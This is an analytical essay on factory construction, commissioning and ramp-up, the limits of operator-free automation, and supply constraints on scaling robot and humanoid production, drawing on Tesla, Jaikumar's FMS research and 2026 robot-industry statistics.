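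Fitting out a factory's interior is often harder than putting up its walls. According to Exyte figures reported in Semiconductor Digest, a large chip factory has a clean room of 40,000 square metres and about 2,000 machines. Each machine needs around 50 connections to power, water, gases and drains, or about 100,000 in total. The machines can take a long time to arrive, and some are very large. One of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, travels in 40 freight containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Automatic transport also requires rails, vehicles and software.

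People do nearly all of this work. Exyte estimates that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour. At 2,000 hours per worker per year, 35 million hours would occupy about 8,750 people for the 24 months of an American project, or about 16,000 for the 13 months of a Taiwanese one. TSMC reported in 2022 that more than 10,000 construction workers had helped at its Arizona site. Taiwan may not need twice as many people as the United States, because its crews work around the clock and, according to Exyte's Herbert Blaschitz, know the work so well that their drawings can leave out half the detail. Blaschitz also recommends testing a digital model of a fab before building it, a service that would bring Exyte business.

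A company can often build faster if it is willing to pay. Fernandes and Rigato tested this with an Indian banking reform that forced some banks to set aside more money against bad loans, which left them with less to lend. Companies that depended on those banks finished their existing projects sooner, even though the reform was unrelated to conditions on building sites. This suggests that technology alone does not fix construction time. For a typical difference in exposure to the reform, the chance of completing a project in a given period rose by 6%, while the number of new projects fell by 7.5%. More expensive credit made early income more valuable, so it became worth paying builders to hurry.

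Building quickly can be expensive. Builders worked day and night on the Pentagon during the Second World War, and its cost rose from a budget of $35 million to $63 million. In 2016 Tesla doubled the crew at its battery plant in Nevada to 1,000 people, who worked two shifts a day, seven days a week. Extra workers also help only up to a point, because concrete has to harden before it can carry walls, and machines have to arrive before workers can connect them.

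### Would an empty factory go up faster?

A factory without operators doesn't need changing rooms, canteens or a large car park, and its machines can stand closer together. A smaller and simpler building should take less time to construct. MTU's turbine-part line and Xiaomi's phone line are much more compact than conventional ones, but neither company has published how much construction time this saved.

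Fernandes and Rigato's data allow a rough estimate. In their Indian projects, a 1% increase in size goes with a 0.18% increase in construction time. If the same relationship held for smaller buildings, construction time would be proportional to

(size)^0.18.

Halving a project's size would then cut its construction time by 12%, and reducing the size to a third would cut the time by 18%. A building that normally takes a year would be ready about six or nine weeks sooner. Size in these data probably means cost rather than floor area, and robots may add more to the cost of a plant than a smaller building saves. Koeva Brooks found that larger projects generally took no longer than smaller ones, in which case the saving in time would be close to zero.

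Finishing the building sooner lets production start sooner only if the machines have already arrived. They had not arrived in the hypothetical gearbox plant or at the second Arizona fab.

Leaving out services for people probably saves the least construction time in the plants that take longest to build. A fab would need its clean room, water treatment, gas lines and power supply even if nobody entered the building, because the manufacturing process depends on them. ABB came closest to promising a benefit when it said in its original announcement that the design "makes the most of every meter of production". It never said how much time the compact layout was supposed to save, and the plant opened nearly two years late.

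## Getting an automated line to full output

After the machines are installed, engineers still have to commission the line and bring it up to full speed. In the hypothetical gearbox plant, commissioning and ramp-up took ten of the 24 months. Removing operators changes these two stages more than any other part of the project. The company no longer has to wait for people to learn the work, but engineers have to program machines to do it.

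### From installation to the planned rate

One station in the gearbox plant presses a bearing into a housing. To automate it, fitters bolt down a robot and a press, align them, and connect power, compressed air and data cables. Electricians check each sensor and emergency stop. A programmer sets where the robot picks up a bearing, how it turns the bearing, where it holds it above the housing, and how far and how hard it pushes. The robot runs through these movements slowly with an empty gripper, then with real parts. Engineers measure the results and correct the program until the bearing sits within tolerance.

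Next they link the station to its neighbours, which brings out problems that didn't appear when each machine ran alone. For example, a conveyor may stop a few millimetres short, or a housing may arrive while the gripper is still in the way. Once the linked line makes acceptable gearboxes, it will probably still be slow and stop often. During ramp-up, engineers remove the most common causes of stoppages and raise the speed, though the higher speed tends to cause new stoppages.

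An operator can start the same job after a short demonstration. The operator turns over a bearing that is upside down and wipes off a metal chip. In a factory without operators, engineers must foresee both problems, or discover them when the line stops, and then add a sensor and a programmed response for each.

Ramchandran Jaikumar, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied this kind of work at the Italian gunmaker Beretta in a 1988 paper, published in Ranta's *Trends and Impacts of Computer Integrated Manufacturing* (1989). The program for machining a single barrel had 6,300 lines. The machine could not see, so programmers had to specify every movement and a response to every possible variation in a casting. An operator beside such a machine could still realign a part or adjust a tool, but without one, the tools and programs had to be right before the line made its first part.

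Faults are also harder to trace. A part may come out slightly wrong because the tool is worn, or because the part, its fixture or its pallet is sitting crookedly. Engineers first have to find out which tools, machines and program made the part. Jaikumar considered tracing such a fault about ten times as complex as finding one at a machine with an operator. Heat causes some of the most difficult errors, because their size varies from one part to the next.

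Engineers can reuse only some of this work on the next product. Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that most robotic assembly processes were specific to one product, so engineers had to develop and debug a new process for each product.

### A hundred stations in a row

Suppose the gearbox line has 100 stations and no space for parts to wait between them, so that one stopped station stops all the others. If each station works 99% of the time and faults occur independently, the share of the time when all 100 work at once is

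0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

If each station works 99.9% of the time, the figure is 90%. The same machines then make about two and a half times as many gearboxes, although each station's uptime has risen by less than one percentage point.

This calculation includes faults that start while the line is already standing still. If stations break down only while they are running, the line works for

1 / (1 + 100 × 0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.50

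of the time, or about half. At 99.9% per station, the two formulas give nearly the same answer.

The sum also shows why a ramp-up can look hopeless shortly before it succeeds. In the next example, each station is initially stopped 4% of the time, and engineers halve that figure every month. The last column uses the first formula.

| Months of work | Each station stopped | Whole line running |
|---|---|---|
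| 0 | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 2% | 13% |
| 2 | 1% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.125% | 88% |

The stations improve at a steady rate, but the line's output hardly moves at first, then rises quickly and levels off.

Operators help mainly by keeping stops short. Suppose a part jams at each station once in 500 cycles, and a cycle takes one minute. An operator at the station frees the part in 15 seconds. Without an operator, a technician needs ten minutes to walk over, open the safety gate, clear the jam and restart the station. By the second formula, the line with operators runs 95% of the time and the line without them 33%. To match the staffed line, the unstaffed one would have to jam 40 times less often, or once in 20,000 cycles at each station.

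Engineers need a long time to eliminate faults that rare, because they have to see a fault before they can study it. Hiring more programmers would not make the fault appear sooner. At one cycle a minute, a station takes two weeks of nonstop running to complete 20,000 cycles, or six weeks if the line runs only a third of the time.

### Space for parts to wait

Buffers between stations reduce the damage from each stop. If the company divides the 100 stations into ten sections of ten, and each station works 99% of the time, a section works about 90% of the time. With very large buffers between sections, the line's output would approach 90% of its maximum instead of 37%.

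Smaller buffers achieve part of this. With a one-minute cycle, ten gearboxes waiting between two sections keep the second one busy through a ten-minute stop in the first, though a long breakdown still stops the whole line. Nine such buffers would hold 90 unfinished gearboxes. After a stop, the first section has to run faster than the second for a while to refill the buffer, so the machines need some spare speed.

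Buffers raise output during ramp-up, but they can slow down the search for faults. Before computer-controlled machines, Beretta kept no more than an hour's work between stations on its lines. Jaikumar gives the example of a defect that comes from the third operation but appears at the fifth. If few parts are waiting in between, workers notice the defect while the conditions that caused it still exist, but if many are waiting, the third station may already be working on a different batch. Cameras or gauges at every station reduce this problem, but engineers have to commission those as well.

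### Jaikumar's comparison of Japan and the United States

In research published in 1986, Jaikumar compared flexible manufacturing systems in Japan and the United States. He found that companies with similar equipment took different amounts of time to start a line, so automation alone does not determine start-up time. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money* gives the sample as 60 Japanese systems and 35 American ones. Adler (1991) reports the development times in *Capitalizing on New Manufacturing Technologies*.

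| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Time to get a system running | 2.5–3 years | 1.25–1.75 years |
| Hours of work to get it running | 25,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of capacity in use | 52% | 84% |
| Different parts per system | 10 | 93 |
| New products a year | 1 | 22 |

At 2,000 hours per person per year, the Japanese systems took about three person-years to develop and the American ones more than 12. Given the development times, that works out to a team of about two people in Japan and four or five in the United States.

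The difference in output is larger still. Five years after deciding to install a system, a typical Japanese company would have had it running for three and a half years at 84% of capacity, which amounts to 2.9 years of full production. An American company would have had two and a quarter years at 52%, or 1.2 years of full production. (This assumes that both reached their usual rate on the first day, which is too generous to both.)

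Jaikumar blamed management, because the machines were similar. At a Seiko watch plant with 150 robots, the 40 workers were engineers who spent their time introducing new products. A heavy-equipment maker in the American Midwest discouraged its workers from making changes and ran its flexible system like a mass-production line. According to Adler, people who cannot picture how a system works inside have trouble telling whether a fault comes from the machine or from how they used it.

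Jaikumar noted in his 1988 paper that Japanese systems were already running unattended at night, while Beretta had not yet achieved this. Japan had more experience of unattended running and was also quicker, so his study is not evidence that removing operators slows a project down. Its averages do not show whether the unattended systems took longer to start than other Japanese systems.

Once a system worked, it could save a great deal of labour. Jaikumar compares one factory before and after automation, at the same monthly output of 11,120 pieces. The number of operators fell from 170 to 36, and the number of machine tools from 90 to 43. The average time a part spent in production, including queues, fell from 91 days to 30.

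*FMS in Use* (Tchijov, 1989) uses a database of 799 systems in 26 countries, which allows a partial check of Jaikumar's results. Japanese companies cut staff by a factor of 6 on average and American ones by 4.7, a much smaller gap than the one in development hours. The database also contradicts Jaikumar's comparison of 10 parts with 93. The average number of products per system was nearly the same, between 172 and 182, in the five main Western user countries, a group that includes Japan. The two studies may have counted products differently or covered different industries, but Jaikumar's comparison is probably not typical.

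The American projects may also have been slow because their systems were larger and more difficult to start. In Tchijov's figures, American systems cost an average of $11.7 million, compared with $7.8 million in Japan, and were the most complex among the five countries. Many served the aerospace industry, which needs very high precision. However, a 50% higher cost seems too small a difference to explain four times as many hours. American companies also usually bought complete systems from a supplier, while many machine builders in Japan and Europe developed parts of their own systems, including software, so their staff presumably understood the equipment better when it failed.

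Meanwhile, the most advanced Japanese companies were moving back to simpler systems, usually with three or four machining centres. A small system should be much easier to bring to full output because it has fewer linked stations that can hold up the others.

### Tesla at Fremont

The best-known case of too much automation is Tesla's assembly of the Model 3, its mass-market electric car, in Fremont, California. Tesla had long aimed to make 5,000 a week. CleanTechnica's *In The Last 7 Days Of Q2, Tesla Produced 5,031 Model 3* (2018) reports that Tesla first reached this rate at the end of June 2018, after more than a year of what its chief executive, Elon Musk, called "production hell".

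| Period in 2018 | Model 3s a week | Tesla's target |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 1,166 or just over 2,000 | 2,500 |
| April to June, average | About 2,200 | — |
| Last week of June | 5,031 | 5,000 |
| July | About 5,000 in several weeks | — |
| July to September, forecast average | 3,800–4,200 | 6,000 by late August |

The lower figure for March is a Bloomberg estimate cited in FreightWaves' *Tesla suspends Model 3 production… again*, and the higher one comes from Digital Trends. Bloomberg may have averaged over a longer period, but both figures are below Tesla's target. In April, Tesla stopped the line for the second time that year and told workers to take holiday or stay at home without pay.

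Several automated systems had caused trouble. For months the slowest part of the plant was the line that made battery modules, the blocks of cells inside a battery pack. Tesla (2018) reported that it had largely solved the problem by improving the original lines and adding several semi-automated ones. It used these while a new automated line, which its engineers had designed and built in Germany, had not yet been installed.

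Musk also told CBS that the plant had a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that did not work, so Tesla removed it. On the same day, 13 April, he wrote on Twitter, "Yes, excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake." He called it his own mistake and added that humans were underrated, according to Fortune (2018). *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Tesla was returning some of the work to people.

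The next bottleneck was general assembly, where people and machines fit components to a painted body. Tesla had designed its main line, GA3, around hundreds of robotic lifters that brought components to the cars (Tesla, 2018). Frequent lifter breakdowns and the line's very dense layout made the ramp-up much more complicated than the company had expected. A line of a hundred linked stations would have similar difficulties, though Tesla has not published the reliability of each lifter.

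#### The line in the tent

Tesla had no room indoors for another assembly line, so it put one in a tent. According to Fortune (2018), Musk said a team built the line, later called GA4, in three weeks with "minimal resources". GA4 copied the layout and processes of Tesla's older line for the Model S and Model X, but used more manual work than GA3. Max Warburton, an analyst who had compared car plants around the world, called the tent "insanity" in Fortune's *'Words Fail Me. It's Insanity.'* (2018).

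The tent gave Tesla the extra output it needed. Musk announced on 16 June that the first car of a new version had come off the line. According to Tesla, GA4, which had not existed a few weeks earlier, made about 20% of all Model 3s in the last week of the month. That is about 1,000 cars, or an annual rate of 52,000.

The main line still made about 4,000 cars that week, two to three and a half times the plant's output at the end of March. The tent therefore accounts for only a quarter to a third of the increase since then. Most of the rest came from getting the existing line to work, partly by removing automation and partly by making it more reliable.

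Tesla could also build GA4 quickly because the line replaced only one stage of production, general assembly. Stamping, body welding, painting, and assembly of powertrains and battery packs remained highly automated, and GA4 could not have worked without them. General assembly made up about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, not counting components. GA4 cost about as much to run per car as GA3, so the robotic lifters had apparently saved Tesla very little while delaying production of a car that many customers had already paid deposits on.

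The 5,031 cars were a peak. Tesla expected to make 50,000 to 55,000 in the following quarter, or about 4,000 a week.

Electrek reported that Tesla was gradually automating more of the Model 3 process again, including a body line that was almost completely automated. For its Shanghai plant, Tesla (2019) planned a simplified second generation of the line with capacity for 150,000 cars a year. That project was probably fast partly because Tesla had learned from its mistakes in Fremont.

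Toyota had already learned this lesson. CleanTechnica's *Highly Automated Tesla Model 3 Production Ramp Just Too Highly Automated* (2018) cites Jeffrey Liker, author of *The Toyota Way*, on how Toyota invested too much in automation too quickly in the late 1970s. Automating work before engineers fully understand it seems to be a recurring mistake in the car industry, so Tesla's problem was not simply inexperience with new technology.

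### Where automation saves time

Automation also has advantages during ramp-up. A company does not have to recruit and train hundreds of people or replace those who leave. Machines do the job the same way on every shift, and once engineers have fixed a fault in a program, the fix applies to every later part.

The greatest advantage comes when a company builds a second line because, as Jaikumar points out, it can copy a program to any identical machine at no cost. When Beretta won a contract to supply pistols to the US Army in 1985, it had to build a factory in the United States. It used its existing programs and started up a plant in Maryland within 18 months. That is somewhat faster than the roughly two years most new American factories took, but still much slower than software spreads.

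In the monthly table above, a first line starts with each station stopped 4% of the time. If engineers transfer enough solutions to start a second line at 0.5%, it runs 61% of the time from the beginning and saves three months. They cannot transfer every solution. One machine's bed may sag slightly at one end while another's does not, so each machine needs its own corrections. A new supplier's castings may also vary in ways that the old program does not cover.

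Simulation can find some mistakes before the equipment arrives. Hans-Jürgen Warnecke, of Germany's Fraunhofer institute for manufacturing engineering, describes an early example from 1988 in the same volume as Jaikumar's paper. His institute's demonstration factory used software to run a transport vehicle through simulated trips, which exposed errors in its routes. In the assembly cell, a computer generated the robot's program from the product's design data while the robot was still building the previous product. A camera measured the wires on each electronic component, and if they were bent out of tolerance, the robot tilted the component and inserted the wires one at a time.

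Beretta tried something similar with a rifle's locking system, which had 26 parts. Engineers simulated the movement of the trigger mechanism and the forces during firing, and wrote the machining programs at the same workstation. Three people finished in three months work that normally took nine people a year. Beretta had chosen conservative components for the test, so the savings might be smaller for a more novel product.

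These examples involved small products and well-defined tasks. A simulation can show that a robot arm will hit a post, but it can show what happens when a bearing is oily only if someone has included oily bearings in the model. In 2004, according to Freitas and Merkle, design software still produced assembly plans with physically impossible steps. Better software should shorten commissioning, when engineers deal with positions, collisions and program errors. It will probably help less during ramp-up, when many of the remaining faults come from real parts and worn machines.

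Another option is to do more of the work before delivery. Freitas and Merkle describe small factories in 12-metre containers, for products such as nails and concrete blocks, with the machinery, wiring and pipes already installed. The supplier can then test the equipment while the customer is still preparing the site. This approach suits a bakery or a nail factory better than a car plant.

Robots that learn from examples could remove much of the programming. By the arithmetic above, though, learning a task quickly matters less than recovering from mistakes. If a robot could detect a jammed part and free it in 15 seconds, as an operator does, the line without operators would run 95% of the time instead of 33%, even if parts jammed as often. If the robot learned the job in an afternoon but needed a technician for every jam, the line would still be stopped for most of the day.

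### Scaling up by hiring

Companies that already have the equipment and parts can often raise output quickly by hiring. Xiaomi's car plant started a second shift about two months after it began recruiting, and Tesla's tent went from an idea to about 1,000 cars a week in about the same time or less. Neither company had to develop a new automatic process first. Hiring could not have helped Tesla in the same way if its body and paint shops had been the bottleneck.

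A slow ramp-up doesn't always mean technical trouble. FANUC's laser plant opened at a quarter of its planned capacity, possibly only because orders were still coming in. A company with customers waiting can sensibly start with operators at the most difficult stations and automate those stations one at a time. Tesla did something like this at Fremont after first trying to automate such stations from the start.

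Long operating hours can partly make up for an unreliable automated line. If technicians are on duty day and night to clear faults, an automated line that runs 37% of a 168-hour week produces for about 62 hours, while an operator-run line that runs 95% of a 40-hour week produces for 38. Adding a second shift brings the operator-run line to 76 hours and puts it ahead again. In the monthly table, the automated line would retake the lead a month later, when it runs 61% of the time, or about 102 hours a week.

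## Expanding output: new lines, suppliers and demand

An automated plant should be quicker to copy than a staffed one, because a company can reuse its programs and many of its fixes for faults on a second line, as Beretta did in Maryland. How much quicker depends on how much of the project is knowledge rather than machines, parts and buildings, which the company has to pay for and wait for again.

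### What a second line inherits

| | Carries over | Needed again |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Programs, settings, responses to known faults | The machines, and a calibration of each one |
| Tooling | Designs of grippers, fixtures and moulds | New sets, unless the old ones have time to spare |
| Building | Drawings and layout | Floor space, and a new hall if the old one is full |
| Power | Load calculations | Cables, transformers and perhaps a larger grid connection |
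| Parts | Approved suppliers and inspection rules | The parts themselves, every day |
| People | Written procedures, some experienced staff | Installers and technicians, plus operators in a staffed plant |

In the hypothetical gearbox plant, a second line in the same hall has to wait ten months for its machines. Commissioning and ramp-up then take eight months without operators or ten with them. If engineers can carry over a share *s* of this later work from the first line, the automated line takes

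10 + 8 × (1 − s) months

and the staffed one 10 + 10 × (1 − s). A staffed line can also reuse its machine programs and borrow experienced workers from the line next to it. Suppose it carries over half of the work, while the automated line carries over three quarters. The staffed line then takes 15 months and the automated one 12. Copying has widened the automated line's lead from two months to three, but neither line can be ready in less than ten.

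Automation's lead could grow if the company builds many lines at once, because ten new lines would spread its experienced operators thinly, while a program can easily be copied to all ten. But automated lines need more engineers to start them. If commissioning an automated line occupies 20 engineers for four months and the company has 40, it can start two lines at a time, and ten lines take 20 months. If copied programs cut the work to two months a line, all ten are ready in ten months. A staffed line with simpler equipment might need only ten engineers for four months. The company could then start four lines at a time and finish all ten in a year, almost as quickly as with copied programs.

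Both kinds of plant also join the same queue for machinery. JMTBA's *The Current Condition of the Japanese Machine Tool Industry* (2026), a release from Japan's association of machine-tool builders, reports orders of 203 billion yen in June 2026, up 52.7% from a year earlier and the first month above 200 billion. With so many companies ordering at once, new machines probably take longer to arrive.

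Some equipment has so much spare capacity that a second line can share it. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, redesigned its robot so that moulds and dies could form parts it had previously cut from solid metal. According to *BotQ*, the company's account of its factory, some parts that used to take over a week to machine now take less than 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, one mould could take about 67 hours to make 12,000 copies of a part, enough for the factory's planned yearly output. At a week each, those copies would have occupied about 230 machine tools all year. The moulds are expensive, but Figure would not need a second set for a second line. In this case, redesigning the product made expansion far easier than removing operators could have.

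### Japan's robot makers in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Japanese robot makers received orders much faster than they could fill them. The Japan Robot Association's quarterly release, *四半期統計（2026年7～9月期）* (2026), reports orders for 67,003 units in July to September, 36.1% more than a year earlier. Production rose by only 8.2%, to 51,414 units.

These figures cover the association's member companies. Most of the units are industrial robots, and the rest are mainly mounting machines, which place electronic components on circuit boards. Mounting machines made up about a tenth of the units shipped but 45% of the value produced, because they are so expensive. Exported mounting machines sold for about 20 million yen on average, compared with about 2.5 million for exported welding robots.

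The association's detailed tables separate the two products by value, in billions of yen:

| Quarter | Robots ordered | Robots produced | Mounting machines ordered | Mounting machines produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 125.7 | 121.2 | 87.0 | 77.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 139.9 | 130.3 | 122.3 | 89.9 |
| January–March 2026 | 154.8 | 139.7 | 130.6 | 95.4 |
| April–June 2026 | 146.8 | 124.1 | 155.1 | 117.5 |
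| July–September 2026 | 177.9 | 132.7 | 136.2 | 118.5 |

Over the year, robot orders rose by 42%, but robot production rose by less than 10%. Production of mounting machines kept up with demand much better, rising by 53% while orders rose by 57%. Orders for these machines had already jumped in the last quarter of 2025, and by the second quarter of 2026 production had nearly reached the level of orders in that first jump. Their makers had about six months longer to react than robot makers, whose orders surged from July to September.

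#### Why orders run ahead

A sudden rise in demand normally shows up in orders before production, because a maker counts an order when the customer signs and counts production when the machine is finished, which may be months later. Early ordering probably also exaggerated the jump in orders, as at FANUC.

This kind of delay explains only part of the gap for robots. If makers had finished every robot three months after the order, they would have produced about 147 billion yen worth in July to September. With a six-month delay, they would have produced about 155 billion. They produced 133 billion. Some customers may have asked for later delivery, but a parts shortage is at least as likely an explanation, since FANUC was short of electronic and mechanical components at the time.

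A shortage of factories is less likely. In the first quarter of 2023, the association's members made robots worth 152 billion yen, about 15% more than in the summer of 2026. Prices and products have changed since then, and some lines may have closed, but most of that capacity presumably still exists.

#### What one quarter can show

The gap was unusually wide in July to September. In 2025 as a whole, orders rose by 20.0% and production by 17.5%, according to JARA's *2025 Results*, which also cover companies outside the association. The members' orders then grew as follows:

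| Quarter | Units ordered | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 54,740 | +17.7% |
| January–March 2026 | 60,412 | +33.0% |
| April–June 2026 | 57,695 | +19.3% |
| July–September 2026 | 67,003 | +36.1% |

The figures for the two winter quarters come from Seisanzai Japan's *Japan's industrial robot orders and production surge in Q4 2025* (2026) and *Japan's industrial robot orders and production value hit record highs in Q1* (2026). For April to June, JARA's *April – June 2026 Results* gives production of 51,437 units, up 11.4%. Production was therefore flat between spring and summer, while orders rose by 16%.

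From the start of 2023 to September 2026, robot orders exceeded production by only 2.5%, partly because members produced robots worth 69 billion yen more than they took in orders in 2023. They were probably clearing a backlog. One quarter's gap is some evidence of how quickly makers can respond to a surprise, but very little evidence of how fast they could grow if they knew that demand would last.

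This surge took the industry by surprise. In June the association raised its January forecast for 2026 orders by 190 billion yen, to 1.22 trillion, according to M Report's *JARA Forecasts Industrial Robot Orders to Reach Record ¥1.22 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The January forecast must have been about 1.03 trillion, slightly less than the total for 2025. Even the June forecast implied growth of only 16.7%, whereas members' orders in the first nine months were up 43%. A company that had planned for a flat year had no reason to order extra machines or parts.

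The longer history also gives robot makers little reason to build far ahead of demand. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, to five million, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots Now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the stock doubles in about eight years.

Chinese robot makers expanded faster than Japanese ones. Xinhua's *前三季度我国工业机器人产量同比增长29.1%* (2026) reports, citing China's statistics bureau, that the country's output of industrial robots rose 29.1% in the first nine months of 2026. The value of Japanese robot production rose about 11% in the same months. The two countries count robots differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that current technology allows faster growth than Japan's. Neither set of figures separates lines that run without operators from lines that have them.

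### The gears in a robot's joints

The precision reducer is the humanoid robot part most likely to run short. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a compact set of gears between the motor and the joint that lowers the speed and raises the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers in a typical humanoid.

They estimate how many humanoids the world could make from its present supply of each component. If *S* is the yearly supply of a component and *n* the number in each robot, the ceiling for that component is

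S / n

and the lowest ceiling limits the whole industry. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs. It makes about two million cycloidal reducers, common in elbows. The robot in their estimate needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, so both supplies run out at 500,000 humanoids a year.

| Component | Humanoids a year from present supply |
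|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain-wave reducers, for wrists and fingers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so 500,000 would be roughly 30 times as many. Reaching that number would take every available reducer, so the practical ceiling is lower, because other industries need reducers too. Factories already make about 570,000 robot arms a year. If each arm uses three cycloidal reducers, which is a guess, arms take 1.7 million of the two million available. The rest would be enough for only about 70,000 humanoids.

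More dexterous hands would lower the ceiling again. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand. Denain and Rivière think such designs could require three or more times as many reducers per robot, which would cut the ceiling to about 170,000 or less. Figure's new hand has more actuators than an entire robot, according to its chief executive, Brett Adcock (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*). But many warehouse jobs don't require fingers, and better software can sometimes make up for a simple gripper.

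#### How fast reducer output could grow

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres, and the factories need no clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accept low margins, and many are in the same industrial districts as the robot makers they supply. Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect output to reach at least twice today's level by 2028 and four times by 2030. If demand suddenly became enormous, they think output could plausibly reach 10 to 30 times today's level, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

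Their minimum amounts to one doubling about every two years. Humanoid production has recently doubled every six months, but from a tiny base and largely for research and marketing, so the trend may not last. If it did, production would grow from 16,000 to 500,000 in five doublings, by about the middle of 2028. Doubling the supply of reducers would allow humanoid production to double once more, which would take another six months. After that, humanoid makers could grow only as fast as their suppliers.

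Four times as many reducers would be enough for two million humanoids, but current supplies of torque sensors and encoders would limit production to 1.25 million. Suppliers of these components would also have to expand, although Denain and Rivière think public data understate how many the world makes.

A robot factory cannot overcome such a shortage by running without operators. Suppose a plant builds one robot an hour for 80 hours a week and receives enough reducers each week for 80 robots. If it removes its operators and runs all night, it still makes 80 robots a week.

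Unattended running could help much more at the reducer factory, because cutting and grinding gears is machining. A supplier that increased its running time from 80 hours a week to 168 could make up to 2.1 times as many gears with the same machine tools. That one-time gain would cover the doubling expected by 2028, if the supplier also got enough steel and bearings and could harden and test the extra gears.

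### The newest robot factories

Recently built factories for humanoids have ambitious targets, but their output so far is small.

| Factory | Planned output | Actual output | What machines do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agility's RoboFab | 10,000 a year | Estimated 150–500 a year | Share not published; 500 staff planned |
| Figure's BotQ | 12,000 a year on the first line | 1,000 robots of the current model by November 2026 | Greasing gearboxes, testing and loading battery cells |
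| Yaskawa's new plant | — | In full operation since July 2026 | AI-equipped robots assemble similar robots |

A dash means that accounts of the plant give no figure.

#### RoboFab

Agility makes Digit, a two-legged robot that carries boxes in warehouses and factories. In 2024 it planned to make hundreds of them at its new plant in Salem, Oregon, then thousands the following year and eventually 10,000 (Fortune (2024)). Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, still describes the plant as designed for up to 10,000 robots a year.

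Denain and Rivière's estimate of 150 to 500 robots a year may even be too high for the number that reach customers. Agility had net sales of $1.8 million in 2025 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The parts for one Digit cost $125,000, so those sales would have paid for the parts of about 14 robots. Sales could understate the number delivered, because Agility also rents robots out and receives the income from each one over several years. But its robots had worked only about 65,000 hours for customers by June 2026. At 2,000 hours a year, one robot would take about 32 years to do that much work, which suggests a fleet of dozens.

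Demand seems to limit Agility's output more than its factory does. Agility's committed orders of more than $300 million come from one three-year contract for 1,000 robots, with a customer it has not named, and depend on the company meeting certain milestones (GeekWire). RoboFab would fill that contract in about five weeks at 10,000 robots a year, or in two years at 500 a year, which is still within the contract's term.

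Agility's own plans are well below its RoboFab factory's target of 10,000 robots a year. Dynamo, an investment firm that analysed the company's stock-market filing, reports an illustrative schedule with about 800 of the next model at work in 2027, 7,000 in 2030 and up to 25,000 in 2035. Unless many robots need replacing, Agility would have to build an average of about 2,100 a year until 2030 and at most 3,600 a year from then to 2035.

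Money is another obstacle. At $125,000 a robot, parts for 10,000 robots a year would cost $1.25 billion. Agility raised about $465 million when it went public in November 2026 (Megaw, 2026, *Oregon Maker of Humanoid Robots Goes Public, Raising $465 Million*).

#### BotQ

Figure's factory has made more visible progress. By late April 2026 it had delivered over 350 robots of the current model, the Figure 03, and produced over 9,000 actuators, the motorised units that drive the joints. Figure reports that it raised production from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days.

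The rate of one robot an hour was evidently a demonstration, not a daily routine. Koetsier reports that Figure had built its 1,000th Figure 03 by early November, about 650 more than it had built a little over six months earlier. That is between three and four a day. At one an hour, a line would have built those 650 in 27 days running nonstop, or in about 16 weeks at 40 hours a week. Even running nonstop, it would build only 8,760 a year, so the first line would have to run faster to reach its stated 12,000.

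Technical problems account for some of the difference. In April, over 80% of finished robots passed their final tests at the first attempt, and the rest needed more work. Figure also had to inspect and approve hundreds of suppliers because, unlike carmakers, humanoid makers cannot buy complete modules from an established industry. Demand may matter as much. Many of the robots went to Figure's own researchers or collected data to train its AI, and the company has already designed the next model, so it has good reason not to stockpile the current one.

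BotQ is not a dark factory. Its lines have more than 150 workstations, and when Figure announced the plant, it had automated only a few steps where machines were clearly faster or more precise. Figure planned for its humanoids to assemble parts and carry goods at BotQ before the end of 2025. The company's list of where its robots had gone by April 2026 includes research, data collection, housework trials and commercial projects, but not production-line work. Figure aims to make 100,000 robots in four years. That is an average of 25,000 a year, about 20 times its pace between April and November.

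#### Yaskawa and the Chinese makers

Yaskawa, an established Japanese maker of industrial robots, has gone further in using robots to assemble robots. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026) describes a new factory where the assembling robots can plan their own movements from broad instructions. When a robot fails to fasten a screw, it tries again, which raised the success rate from 99% to more than 99.9%.

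For a robot arm with 100 screws, that small change raises the chance that every screw goes in without help from 37% to 90%, by the same arithmetic as for the gearbox line's 100 stations. Yaskawa can copy the retry software to every later line, but each robot still needs the same number of screws, motors and reducers.

Chinese companies have expanded most clearly in four-legged robots. Denain and Rivière put world production at about 81,000 in 2025, doubling every ten months. Unitree, which also makes humanoids, has about 40% of the market, or roughly 32,000 robots a year. Its cheapest model costs about $1,600, and Chinese prices are more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics. By charging so little, Chinese companies have found customers for tens of thousands of robots, which Agility and Figure have not yet done. Four-legged robots are also simpler to build than humanoids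 and need fewer small reducers.

### Growing quickly with operators

Some of the fastest expansions in industrial history relied on large numbers of workers. Denain and Rivière compare production growth before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column converts the later growth rates into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
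| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
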